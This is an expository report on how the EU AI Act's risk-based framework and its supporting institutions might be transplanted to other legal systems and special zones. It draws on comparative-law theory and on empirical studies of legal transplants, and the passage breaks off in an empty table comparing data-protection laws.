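# Transplanting AI governance frameworks across legal systems and regulatory enclaves

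## What is being moved: risk tiers, the institutions behind them, and the zones that may receive them

A legal transplant is a rule, concept or institution that one legal system (the recipient) takes from another (the source). Scholars dispute whether the term is apt, since a rule seldom works the same way after it moves. In AI law the main source is the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, calls the law the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Other governments have since passed similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) counts it as part of a worldwide consolidation of risk-based rules. Some states also contain zones with their own laws and courts, such as the financial centres in Dubai and Astana, where an AI firm may operate under different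 rules from the rest of the country.

What a country takes from the AI Act affects whether the borrowed rules have any effect in institutions unlike Europe's, and whether special zones serve as places to test AI rules or to escape them. The visible part of the Act is a short scheme that sorts AI systems by risk. That scheme relies on standards organisations, certifiers, inspectors and courts, most of them older than the Act, and a country does not acquire these by translating the statute.

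### The tiers

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the more dangerous classes. The Commission lists four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable risks, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping face images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The ninth, added in 2026, covers systems built to generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider (the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market) also breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. Even a ban therefore requires someone competent to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

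High-risk systems are the most heavily regulated ones that the law still allows. An AI system is in this class if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and must pass an outside check under those laws. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Software that sorts job applications is on this list. The provider of a listed system can avoid the high-risk duties by documenting why the system poses no significant risk and registering it. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter for the view that industry lobbying made this exemption broad.

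The Act requires transparency for limited-risk systems. Providers must ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content. Most systems are minimal-risk and carry no duties specific to that class.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have no single use by which to classify them, so they have a separate set of rules based on what they can do. The strictest of these rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

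### What the tiers rest on

The Commission took much of this machinery from EU product-safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that set a common framework for those laws. The main enforcement bodies, called market surveillance authorities, also come from product law. In a sense the Act was already a transplant, from products such as lifts and toys to software, but it stayed inside a legal system that had inspectors and laboratories.

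In product law of this type, legislators state requirements in general terms and standards organisations turn them into technical specifications. A firm that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard with official recognition) is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. The statute itself therefore contains few numbers. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework fixes what level of risk is acceptable. In aviation, they note, a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per working hour. They propose that a public authority set a comparable figure for each AI system and then test against it statistically. A country that copies Article 15 without any source of standards will have an accuracy requirement but no specification of what level is appropriate.

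To see how the parts fit together, suppose a company builds cameras that pick faces out of a crowd and compare them with a list of people barred from football matches, and a city wants them for its stadium. The high-risk rules for such a system start in December 2027. From then on, the system would have to go through the following steps.

The company classifies the system itself. This one is easy to classify because remote biometric identification is in the first entry of Annex III. Borderline products are harder, and the Commission was due to publish guidelines on them by 2 February 2026. It missed that date, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and the law firm Arthur Cox was still describing a draft in mid-June in *EU AI Act* (2026).

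Next the company sets up a quality management system and assembles its evidence on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For face identification, human oversight means that two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The company can use harmonised standards at this stage, but the European Commission's request to the standards organisations limits the presumption of conformity to standards whose references have appeared in the EU's Official Journal, and to the requirements that those standards cover. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is no substitute, because the Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management that the Act requires.

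The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider does this alone, but biometric systems are an exception. The company may check its own cameras only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has examined and then, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains, officially reported to the Commission and the other member states. Missing standards therefore mean more work for notified bodies. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) records that scholars have criticised the reliance on these bodies because they are private organisations with contracts with the providers they assess. Another complaint is that nobody independent checks the many systems that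 never reach a notified body.

After a successful assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, enters it in an EU database and sells it. From then on, the market surveillance authority is responsible and can demand documents, order corrections and take the system off the market.

The city also has duties, many of them from outside the AI Act. It must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it switches the cameras on. EU data-protection law also applies in full, so cameras with a valid CE mark can still be illegal to use. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the company's documentation through the market surveillance authority. A fan whom the system wrongly turns away can sue under data-protection or discrimination law. If the judges are unsure what a provision means, they can ask the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer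 applies in all 27 member states.

### Unfinished at home

Much of this apparatus does not exist yet, even in Europe. The Commission asked the two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was published in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. The legal presumption of conformity needed a further decision by the Commission, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard became applicable for that purpose. The other standards were still in development that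 month. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points firms to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

The process for developing the standards is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

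The designation of notified bodies is also late. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation under the AI Act might start only in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the medical products waiting for them. As a stopgap, notified bodies already designated under EU product law may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

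That stopgap is part of the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which mainly postponed the high-risk rules. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they were postponed because the standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
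|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ninth prohibition | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
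| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also narrowed the Act's scope. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, and machinery now falls under its own sectoral law instead of directly under the Act. Under a grace period, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

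A recipient country that copied the high-risk tier in 2025 or 2026 copied duties that no European authority had yet enforced. It could borrow the wording and the reasoning behind it, but it had no enforcement practice to learn from.

### The zones

In this report, an enclave is a territory or legal zone inside a state where special rules replace some of the state's ordinary law. The state that creates it, called the host state, can also change or abolish it. People use "zone" and "sandbox" loosely for several arrangements that displace quite different amounts of law.

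Financial free zones displace the most of the host state's legal system. They have their own commercial law, their own financial regulator and usually their own courts. The best-known is the Dubai International Financial Centre, whose courts work in English and follow a common-law model, although the country's ordinary legal system does neither. Such a zone could in principle adopt an AI statute together with a regulator and judges to apply it, but it could not replace the law that the host state reserves for itself, typically criminal law.

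The special economic zone is a much wider category. It usually offers lower taxes and customs duties, quicker permits, or easier rules on land and foreign ownership, but keeps the ordinary courts and most of the law in place. An AI company may find cheap land for a data centre there and still face the same law on how it can use its system to assess job applicants.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited programme in which selected firms test a product under relaxed or clarified rules. It need not be a physical place, and the firms can be anywhere in the country. Under the AI Act, the provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system before it goes on sale, in real-world conditions if necessary. A firm that follows the plan in good faith is protected from administrative fines but is still liable for damage it causes. Each member state must have at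 least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

These differences affect how useful each arrangement is for regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where or how to operate to come under lighter rules while keeping the same customers. A sandbox is temporary, and its regulator monitors the few firms it admits. A free zone is open-ended and admits anyone who qualifies for registration, so firms seeking lighter rules are more likely to use it. It may also be a better place to observe how a full set of rules performs over years.

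### When a borrowed rule takes hold

Governments announce AI laws more often than anyone checks what became of them, so it helps to fix in advance what success would look like. A rule takes hold in four steps:

1. The legislature or government enacts it.
2. The bodies it needs exist, with staff and powers.
3. Those bodies apply it in real cases.
4. Firms and public agencies change what they do.

Each step requires different evidence. An official gazette shows whether a law has been enacted. Appointments and budgets show whether the bodies exist, and certificates, orders and fines show whether they act. Firms' conduct is the hardest evidence to interpret, because firms may change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the local statute. For example, a multinational that follows EU rules everywhere will look compliant even in a country whose regulator has never opened an investigation, which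 lawyers call the de facto Brussels effect.

The AI Act is itself an example of a law that passes the first step and fails the second. As an EU regulation, it is law in every member state without further enactment, and its chapter on governance has applied since 2 August 2025. Each state needs a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the office that vets notified bodies. Yet when the Commission delayed its guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026, several member states had still not designated their enforcement bodies, as Digital Watch reported. The amending regulation of that July lists the delay in designating national authorities among its reasons for postponement. In those states the Act was law, but no designated office could have ordered the stadium cameras off the market. These states had decades of product-safety law and a legal duty to designate the authorities,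 so a recipient country that stalls at the same point may simply be slow. Evidence from the later steps is needed to show that its law was never meant to work.

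## The dispute over whether law can be moved at all

A country that stalls after copying a foreign rule may have copied one that cannot work there. Comparative lawyers have disagreed for half a century about how likely that is. The sceptical view goes back at least to Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that a nation's laws ought to fit its people so closely that only by a great coincidence could they suit another nation.

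Two scholars in Britain introduced the transplant metaphor almost simultaneously in 1974, according to *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation*. Otto Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, used it to warn law reformers. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law then at Edinburgh, used it to describe what he considered the ordinary way law develops.

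### Borrowing as the normal case

Watson started from the paradox that many people regard law as the spirit of a nation, yet nations have constantly taken their law from others. The second edition of his *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974) has examples from ancient Near Eastern rules on oxen that gore people to English law in New Zealand. In one, the Visigoths' rules on marital property became the law of the Iberian Peninsula, then went from Spain to California, which had little else in common with a Visigothic kingdom, and spread to other western states.

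The largest case is Roman law. Around 1070, scholars in Bologna began to study the law books of Justinian, who had ruled in Constantinople five centuries earlier. No government had asked them to, and the texts had no legal force, as Graziadei (2006) explains in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*. But universities taught from these books, and their graduates became judges, advocates and administrators who used Roman concepts in their work. Political approval came later. England, where practitioners rather than university-trained doctors of law staffed the central courts, adopted much less Roman law.

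Watson explained such borrowing by the habits of lawyers. Judges have to justify their decisions by citing an authority, which can be a respected foreign text but not a rule they have just invented. A society may therefore acquire a rule for reasons that have little to do with its needs. Watson discusses chance and mistake among the causes of the Scottish reception of Roman law.

Pierre Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, quoted Watson's boldest conclusions against him. Watson had written that moving legal rules is socially easy, and that drafting one basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be relatively easy. In 1976, answering Kahn-Freund, he added that a country can adopt a rule without any real knowledge of the social and political context it came from.

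Most of Watson's evidence comes from private law, such as sale, marriage and compensation for damage. These rules need courts and trained lawyers, which the recipients generally had. In *Legal Irritants*, the sociologist of law Gunther Teubner (1998) cites William Ewald's work on the American Revolution, which roughly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law, where politics changed the rules directly. A high-risk category for AI systems is public law, and it needs regulators, certifiers and standards. Watson also held that comparative lawyers should ask whether similar rules exist, not how they operate in society, which would leave them unable to tell a working rule from one that everybody ignores.

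### Kidneys and carburettors

The legal theorist Twining lists several assumptions about borrowed law that remain widespread even though scholars have challenged them. One is that reception is mostly technical and seldom political. Kahn-Freund had attacked that assumption from the start.

He compared transplanting a kidney, where the surgeon must ask whether the new body will reject it, with moving a carburettor from one car to another, where the mechanic only has to fit it properly. He placed legal rules on a continuum between the two. An international standard for shipowners' liability is close to the carburettor, and the rules that allocate power within a state are close to the kidney.

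Montesquieu thought that climate, soil, religion, trade and customs all tied law to its place. Kahn-Freund argued that industry, cities and mass media had loosened most of those ties, but that political ties had tightened. Dictatorships differ from democracies and presidential systems from parliamentary ones, and in every country organised groups such as unions, employers, churches and the legal profession hold a share of power. A legislator who wants to copy a foreign rule should therefore ask whether it depends on a distribution of power that does not exist at home, and whether domestic organised groups would accept it.

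Kahn-Freund used divorce law as evidence that culture no longer decides whether law can be moved. England had just taken even details of its divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand, although one would expect divorce to be among the hardest areas of law to move. Neighbouring Ireland still banned divorce, which he attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. The English jury faced a different obstacle in France and Germany. Liberals introduced it there in the nineteenth century, but it did not suit the division of power between judges and advocates, and the legal profession hated it. Both countries later replaced it with mixed panels of judges and lay people, and hardly anyone objected.

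His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, much of which came from American labour law. An American collective agreement was usually a formal document for a single plant, so a court could enforce it as a contract. A British one was often a stage in continuous bargaining and relied on unwritten custom. The Act also let a court decide which union an employer had to recognise and whether a strike threatened the national economy. An American president can leave such policy choices to courts and commissions, but in Britain ministers are supposed to answer for them to Parliament.

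Kahn-Freund expected these parts of the Act to fail. He thought its rules against unfair dismissal, a diluted version of German law, were much easier to copy, because they protect individual workers without rearranging power between unions, employers and the state. Later in 1974, after a change of government, Parliament repealed the Act but re-enacted its unfair dismissal rules.

That is an impressive match, but the test is hard to apply in advance, because anyone can find a powerful opponent once a rule has failed. Kahn-Freund wondered whether Dublin would ever accept divorce, and Irish voters did in 1995. The Church had lost influence by then, which fits his theory, but any result would fit unless somebody measured the Church's power separately from the vote. Teubner makes a different criticism, that Kahn-Freund was writing during the Cold War and gave too much weight to politics compared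 with the economy. The wider literature may have erred the other way, since *Why Legal Transplants?* describes that literature's treatment of power as anaemic.

### Only the words travel

Legrand denied that legal transplants happen at all. He argued that a rule consists of words and the meaning lawyers give them, which depends on their training and on assumptions they absorbed much earlier. In his view, an English child is already a common-law lawyer in the making before she has thought of studying law. When a second country adopts the words, its lawyers read them with their own assumptions and give them another meaning, so the result is a new rule. Only "a meaningless form of words", in a phrase that Peukert quotes, can move from one country to another.

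His example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, decided in 1982 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The judges held that anyone challenging a public body on public-law grounds must use a special procedure, judicial review, rather than an ordinary lawsuit. French law had drawn English lawyers to this separation of public from private law. In France, the separation had developed alongside inquisitorial court procedure, a distinct state administration and judges with administrative expertise. England had none of these, and its lawyers long argued about which cases were public and whether the distinction made sense. Legrand concluded that they had turned a French formula into an English rule.

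The example shows that meaning can change when law moves, but not that it always must or that nothing useful arrives. Legrand concedes that he makes his general claim before any empirical demonstration, and Teubner asks how Legrand would explain the many institutions that have moved quickly and smoothly between Western societies.

A rule's meaning can also change in the country where it originated. French lawyers used one unlikely article of their civil code to develop a general system of strict liability (liability without fault) for damage caused by things in a person's custody. Graziadei reports that Italy and the Netherlands, which had copied the code, did not do the same. Lawyers outside France often stayed closer to the text than the French did. By Legrand's definition, the French rule became a different rule within France.

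### A quarrel over facts or over a word

Watson replied after a meeting in Maastricht in 2000 and accused Legrand of caricature. He wrote that he had never thought a borrowed rule works exactly as it did at home, and could hardly imagine that anyone did. He also meant that concepts, institutions and whole structures can move, not only statutes. Justinian's lawyers, for example, adopted the structure of a second-century textbook by the jurist Gaius, and that structure eventually reached the modern civil codes. Watson added that a rule has different effects even within one country. A ban on cocaine means something different to a small dealer who hopes to escape the ghetto than to the police or a recreational user.

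Watson suspected that he and Legrand were talking at cross-purposes because they used "transplant" in different senses. Watson counted the copying of a rule as the transplant and treated what became of the rule afterwards as a separate question, while for Legrand a transplant would have to arrive with its meaning intact. Watson illustrated this with a tomato seedling that a customer buys and plants in different soil, with different fertiliser and sun, where it may flourish or wither. As Watson understood him, Legrand would have to say that it is no longer the same plant and that nobody has transplanted anything.

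Watson and Legrand both discuss the Roman rules on when ownership of goods, and the risk of losing them, pass from seller to buyer. Watson noted that pre-revolutionary France and the Prussian code of 1794 both accepted these rules. Legrand answered that a Latin text for sixth-century Constantinople, French rules for the old monarchy and German rules for feudal Prussia are three different things. Once each man has defined his terms, they so far agree about every document and differ only over what to call the result.

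Suppose a horse dies after the parties have agreed on the sale but before the seller hands it over. Whether French and Prussian judges would have put the loss on the same person is a question of fact that neither Watson's argument nor Legrand's settles. If the judges would generally have agreed, that would suggest that the shared rule made the two systems more alike, as Watson maintained. If they would have disagreed, Legrand would have some of the evidence he lacked.

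Legrand answers the first result by pointing out that the same solution does not imply the same reasoning, since one can reach six by multiplying three by two or by adding five and one. This distinction matters more to a scholar trying to understand French legal thought than to a job applicant rejected by a faulty program, who mainly needs the regulator to act.

The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of words, but two factual questions remain. The first is whether shared wording makes legal systems more alike in practice. The second is whether a borrower has to understand the context a law comes from. Kahn-Freund insisted that it does and Watson denied it, and researchers have since studied the question statistically.

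### Good faith as an irritant

Other writers have changed the metaphor. Graziadei thinks that scholars chose "transplant" because they had no better word, and notes that many lawyers outside the common-law world speak of the circulation of legal models. The comparative lawyer Esin Örücü prefers "transposition", a term from music, where players shift a melody into a key that suits their instruments. Her metaphor draws attention to the people who adjust the law and to the possibility that they do it badly.

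Teubner prefers the term "legal irritant" because "transplant" suggests only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection, and an organ that stays the same throughout. In his account, a foreign rule unsettles the lawyers who receive it, and they rework both the rule and the law around it. The rule may also unsettle the part of society it deals with, such as business or medicine, where people react according to their own concerns rather than legal doctrine. Their reaction creates new problems for the lawyers, and the cycle continues until both sides settle down.

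How much has to change when a law is transplanted depends on how tightly the law is tied to the activity it governs. If the tie is loose, only the lawyers have to adjust, but if it is tight, the activity must also change for the rule to work as it did before.

His test case was good faith in contracts. A 1993 European directive made a term in a consumer contract unfair if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it caused a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Britain put this into law in 1994, although its courts had repeatedly refused to adopt a general doctrine of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords had described a duty to negotiate in good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

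In Germany, by contrast, good faith had become one of the main tools of contract law. Judges used it to adapt the rigid civil code of 1900 to the upheavals of the following decades. They added duties the contract did not mention, limited the use of contractual rights, and rewrote bargains after drastic changes in circumstances, while professors arranged the decisions into an elaborate system.

Teubner argues that this suited the German economy. Banks financed companies for the long term, firms cooperated with the same suppliers for years, and business associations negotiated technical standards and contract terms. Partners who depend on each other may benefit from a judge who can order them to renegotiate. British companies had short-term finance, stronger pressure to compete and weak associations, so the same duties would have had little long-term cooperation to support.

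He therefore expected British judges to develop good faith case by case, around common relationships such as landlord and tenant, without building a German-style system. He also expected British business to be indifferent to duties of cooperation, so good faith would have a strong effect only if judges used it to forbid abuses by powerful companies. The common wording would then produce new differences between Britain and Germany.

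Standard contract terms show how this could happen. German courts did not distinguish between terms drafted by a single company and terms drafted by a trade association. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), on Teubner's reading, the House of Lords held it against a seed merchant that the whole trade used the same limit on liability.

These were forecasts, and Teubner called his central one a guess. Later cases partly support them. In *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank* (2001), the House of Lords took good faith in the consumer rules to mean fair and open dealing, without hidden traps. That restrains the stronger party, as he predicted. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), a High Court judge found an implied duty of good faith in a distribution contract between two companies and said that some long-term business relationships call for communication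 and cooperation. The judge derived the duty from the context of the particular contract, a method Teubner foresaw, but its content is closer to the German duties than his account of British business would suggest.

The theory is also hard to refute, because almost every outcome fits it if any unforeseen development counts as irritation and indifference is possible too. It can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand which activity the rule is tied to. For the EU's high-risk category, one candidate is technical standard-setting. The category depends on it much as German contract law depended on terms and standards that associations had negotiated. A country where ministries or a few large firms set technical standards would need another way to give the category content.

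### Four predictions for "high-risk"

A country might copy the EU's high-risk category, including the entry for software that sorts job applications. None of the four scholars wrote about such a law, but each position implies predictions about it that evidence could contradict.

| Position | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson: rules move easily | Countries with very different economies and politics adopt the category, often without studying how it works in Europe. Local lawyers and officials use it, and their decisions come to resemble European ones. | Only countries that already resemble EU members adopt it, or local lawyers never rely on the text. |
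| Kahn-Freund: power decides | Definitions and lists pass almost unchanged. Legislators weaken or delay the parts that would let an independent regulator overrule ministries, the police or large firms, or they leave the regulator without staff. | A regulator acts against groups that observers had identified beforehand as strong enough to stop it. |
| Legrand: only words travel | Officials apply the same heading according to local ideas of harm, so a recruitment program is high-risk in one country and exempt in another with the same text. | Regulators who work separately classify borderline systems alike and give the same reasons. |
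| Teubner: the rule irritates | The category acquires a new legal function. Firms respond in ways the drafters did not plan, for example by redesigning or relabelling products, and lawmakers then respond to the firms. | After years of enforcement, the category works just as it does in Europe, or firms meet it with indifference although it concerns how they design and sell their products. |

Some results would fit more than one row. Kahn-Freund would expect a law to go unapplied if powerful groups had opposed it, but if nobody had opposed it, the failure to apply it would count against him. Classifications that match Europe's would count against Legrand only if local officials had reached them by reading their own law, because the de facto Brussels effect could produce the same match without any local interpretation.

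The predictions also become testable at different times. Budgets, appointments and the text of the statute can provide evidence for or against Kahn-Freund's prediction in the first year, but testing Legrand's and Teubner's requires decisions in real cases.

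## What makes borrowed law work: the measured evidence

Watson, Kahn-Freund and Legrand argued from examples they had picked themselves. In the 1990s the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny began to compare whole countries. They adopted Watson's premise that most countries got their law from a few legal families, and found that countries in the English common-law family gave shareholders and creditors the strongest rights on paper. Some economists inferred that a poor country would grow faster if it imported the right code.

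In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001, published in a journal in 2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tested a rival explanation on the same 49 countries. They suspected that how a country received its law mattered more than which legal family the law came from. Their results support that view, and they called the finding the transplant effect.

### The transplant effect

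Their theory starts from demand for law. People use a law if they understand it and it fits their affairs, which gives them a reason to want good courts and to pay for them. Judges and lawyers get practice and improve the law. If a law makes little sense to people, they avoid it or officials misapply it. Trust in the courts then falls, and demand falls further.

To test this, the researchers classified ten countries as origins because they had developed their formal legal order largely from within: Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and four Nordic countries. The other 39 were transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if it met either of two criteria. The first was adaptation, which meant that its lawmakers had changed the foreign law to suit local conditions, or had at least made an informed choice between alternatives. The second was familiarity, which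 meant that its people already knew the law's basic principles, through a shared legal history or because settlers had brought the law with them. Eleven transplants were receptive and 28 were not.

Japan passed the adaptation test. Its government reorganised the courts in the 1870s and introduced Western law gradually through court decisions. Early drafts of its codes followed French law, but it later chose a mainly German model and left room for local custom. Colombia failed both tests. It copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly but dropped the requirement that new corporations get state approval, a rule still common in Europe. It adopted that rule at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. Nobody has found a reason for either change in the legislative records.

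The outcome they wanted to explain was "legality", the effectiveness of a country's legal institutions. They built it from five survey ratings for the years 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten:

Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk of contract repudiation

The weights come from principal components analysis, a method that merges overlapping measures into one index while keeping as much of the variation between countries as possible. This index kept 84.6% of that variation. Scores ranged from 8.5 to 21.9 and averaged 16.

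The estimation had two steps, from reception to legality and from legality to income. The researchers began with all their variables and removed, one at a time, those that made no detectable difference. Two equations remained, in which each description in brackets counts as 1 if it fits the country and 0 if it does not:

Legality = 16.73 − 3.02 × (unreceptive transplant) − 2.06 × (French legal family) + 4.27 × (OECD member)

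ln(income per person) = 2.93 + 0.329 × Legality + 0.65 × (French or German legal family)

The first equation has no term for receptive transplants because their legality was statistically indistinguishable from that of the origin countries. A country could therefore import its law and do as well as the countries that had developed their own. Unreceptive transplants scored about three points lower, or 70% of a standard deviation, while belonging to the French legal family lowered the score by 48% of a standard deviation.

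Reception does not appear in the second equation, so it affects income only through legality. Multiplying −3.02 by 0.329 gives about −0.99 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an income 63% lower. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994. The model predicts that it would have been roughly $3,785 if Colombia had been receptive to the same French-family law. Importing German law as carelessly as it had imported Spanish law would have raised it to only $2,690, and importing English law carelessly would have made no difference.

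Berkowitz and his co-authors had further reasons to rank reception above legal family. When they used different legality ratings, for 1997 and 1998, the penalty for unreceptive transplants grew to 87% of a standard deviation, the French penalty shrank to 35%, and the income advantage of German law disappeared. Unreceptive countries averaged 2.89 for shareholder rights, against 3.27 for receptive countries, and 2.58 for creditor rights, against 1.91. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the wording of their investor law was not what held unreceptive countries back.

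### What survives the criticism

The researchers sorted the countries by reading legal histories and judging whether each choice had been informed, when they already knew which countries had become rich. Some cases were unclear to them. Thailand's legal family is listed as French, with a question mark beside English, and the 2001 text includes Sri Lanka among recipients of French law, although its table gives English common law as the main source.

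They reran the analysis after reclassifying several countries whose category was in doubt. When they treated Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, the penalty for unreceptive transplants rose slightly, from 3.02 to 3.47 points. Moving the United States, Finland and Norway from origins to receptive transplants changed nothing, but that check was weak because the final equation treats the two groups alike.

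The sample is a greater problem. Of the 21 origins and receptive transplants, 18 belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, at the start of 1994. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants did. The analysis therefore relies on seven exceptions to separate the effect of poor reception from everything that goes with OECD membership: Argentina, Chile and Israel, which were receptive but not members, and Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, which were members but unreceptive. The evidence on adaptation is thinner still, because only Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan count as receptive through adaptation alone. Of the two tests of receptiveness, adaptation is the only one that a legislature can do much about today.

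Reverse causation is not a serious objection to the first step, since courts in the 1980s cannot have influenced how a country copied a code in the 1850s, but a common cause could explain both the copying and the courts. A state able to send scholars abroad to compare codes probably already had competent officials, who might have produced good courts under any code. The researchers had no data on how well each country's legal order worked before the foreign law arrived. For the countries that settlers founded, they mention the competing theory of Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who attribute present-day institutions to what the first Europeans built there. In the second step, reverse causation is a real possibility, because the data on legality and income come from roughly the same years and rich countries can afford better courts.

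Lawyers have criticised this style of research. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, objects that the economists of legal origins do not distinguish between branches of a country's law and leave little room for change over time. The transplant study has both faults because it gives each country a single label, based on the period when it first received a comprehensive legal order. Its tables class South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong as unreceptive because colonial governments imposed their law, but Singapore and Hong Kong have since become places where foreign companies choose to settle disputes.

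The study is therefore good evidence that countries with similar law on paper can have very different institutions, and weaker evidence that poor reception causes the difference. A legislature cannot use it to estimate how much better an AI statute would work after two years of adaptation. The four Asian cases also suggest that it is better to judge reception law by law than to treat it as a permanent trait of a country.

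### Form without function

The study's historical examples include the limited liability company, which China imported in the early twentieth century. Many firms adopted the label while remaining unincorporated family businesses that raised money from relatives. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for the same pattern in government, where an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful institution without being able to do what that institution does. They took "mimicry" from biology, where a harmless snake may have the colours of a venomous one and so avoid being eaten. "Isomorphic" comes from sociologists who studied why organisations in the same field come to look alike.

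*Building State Capability* (2017) explains why mimicry can last for decades. Donors, lenders and foreign investors can easily see whether an agency has a statute, a board and a strategy, but they find it hard to tell whether it does its job. An official who copies an approved model gets money and recognition, while one who tries an unfamiliar method takes the blame if it fails. Reform projects then count as successes once the law is drafted and the office is open, even though inspectors still carry out no inspections. A related danger is premature load-bearing, in which a weak agency receives so many duties at once that it fails at tasks it could have learned one by one. The book recommends starting from a problem that local people want solved, trying small changes, and keeping the ones that work.

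Mimicry is easier to allege than to establish, because a new agency with no cases may just be slow. Laws that countries copied earlier are therefore more informative than AI laws passed last year.

### The nearest precedent

Data protection is the closest precedent for AI law. A 1995 EU directive required member states to have common principles and independent supervisory authorities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, replaced it. Both spread widely. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Sweden was the first in 1973, and an average of 5.4 more countries have passed one each year since 2020. The International Association of Privacy Professionals counted 144 countries in January 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), because it included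 only comprehensive laws.

Not all of these are copies of European law. *The European model* (Saliou, 2021) reports that Greenleaf compared 39 laws from outside Europe in 2012 and found 32 very similar to the 1995 directive. By 2023 he estimated that the GDPR had significant influence in up to 67 countries outside Europe. In *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (Swift, 2023), he says that countries vary a great deal in which parts they adopt.

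Such counts depend on an expert reading the laws and looking for European features. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) instead compares the texts by computer, using two measures. The Jaccard distance is 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, where X and Y are the sets of word sequences in two laws. It equals 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no word sequences. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between vectors representing the two texts. The paper calibrates both measures on pairs of laws whose relationship historians already know.

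| Pair of laws | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
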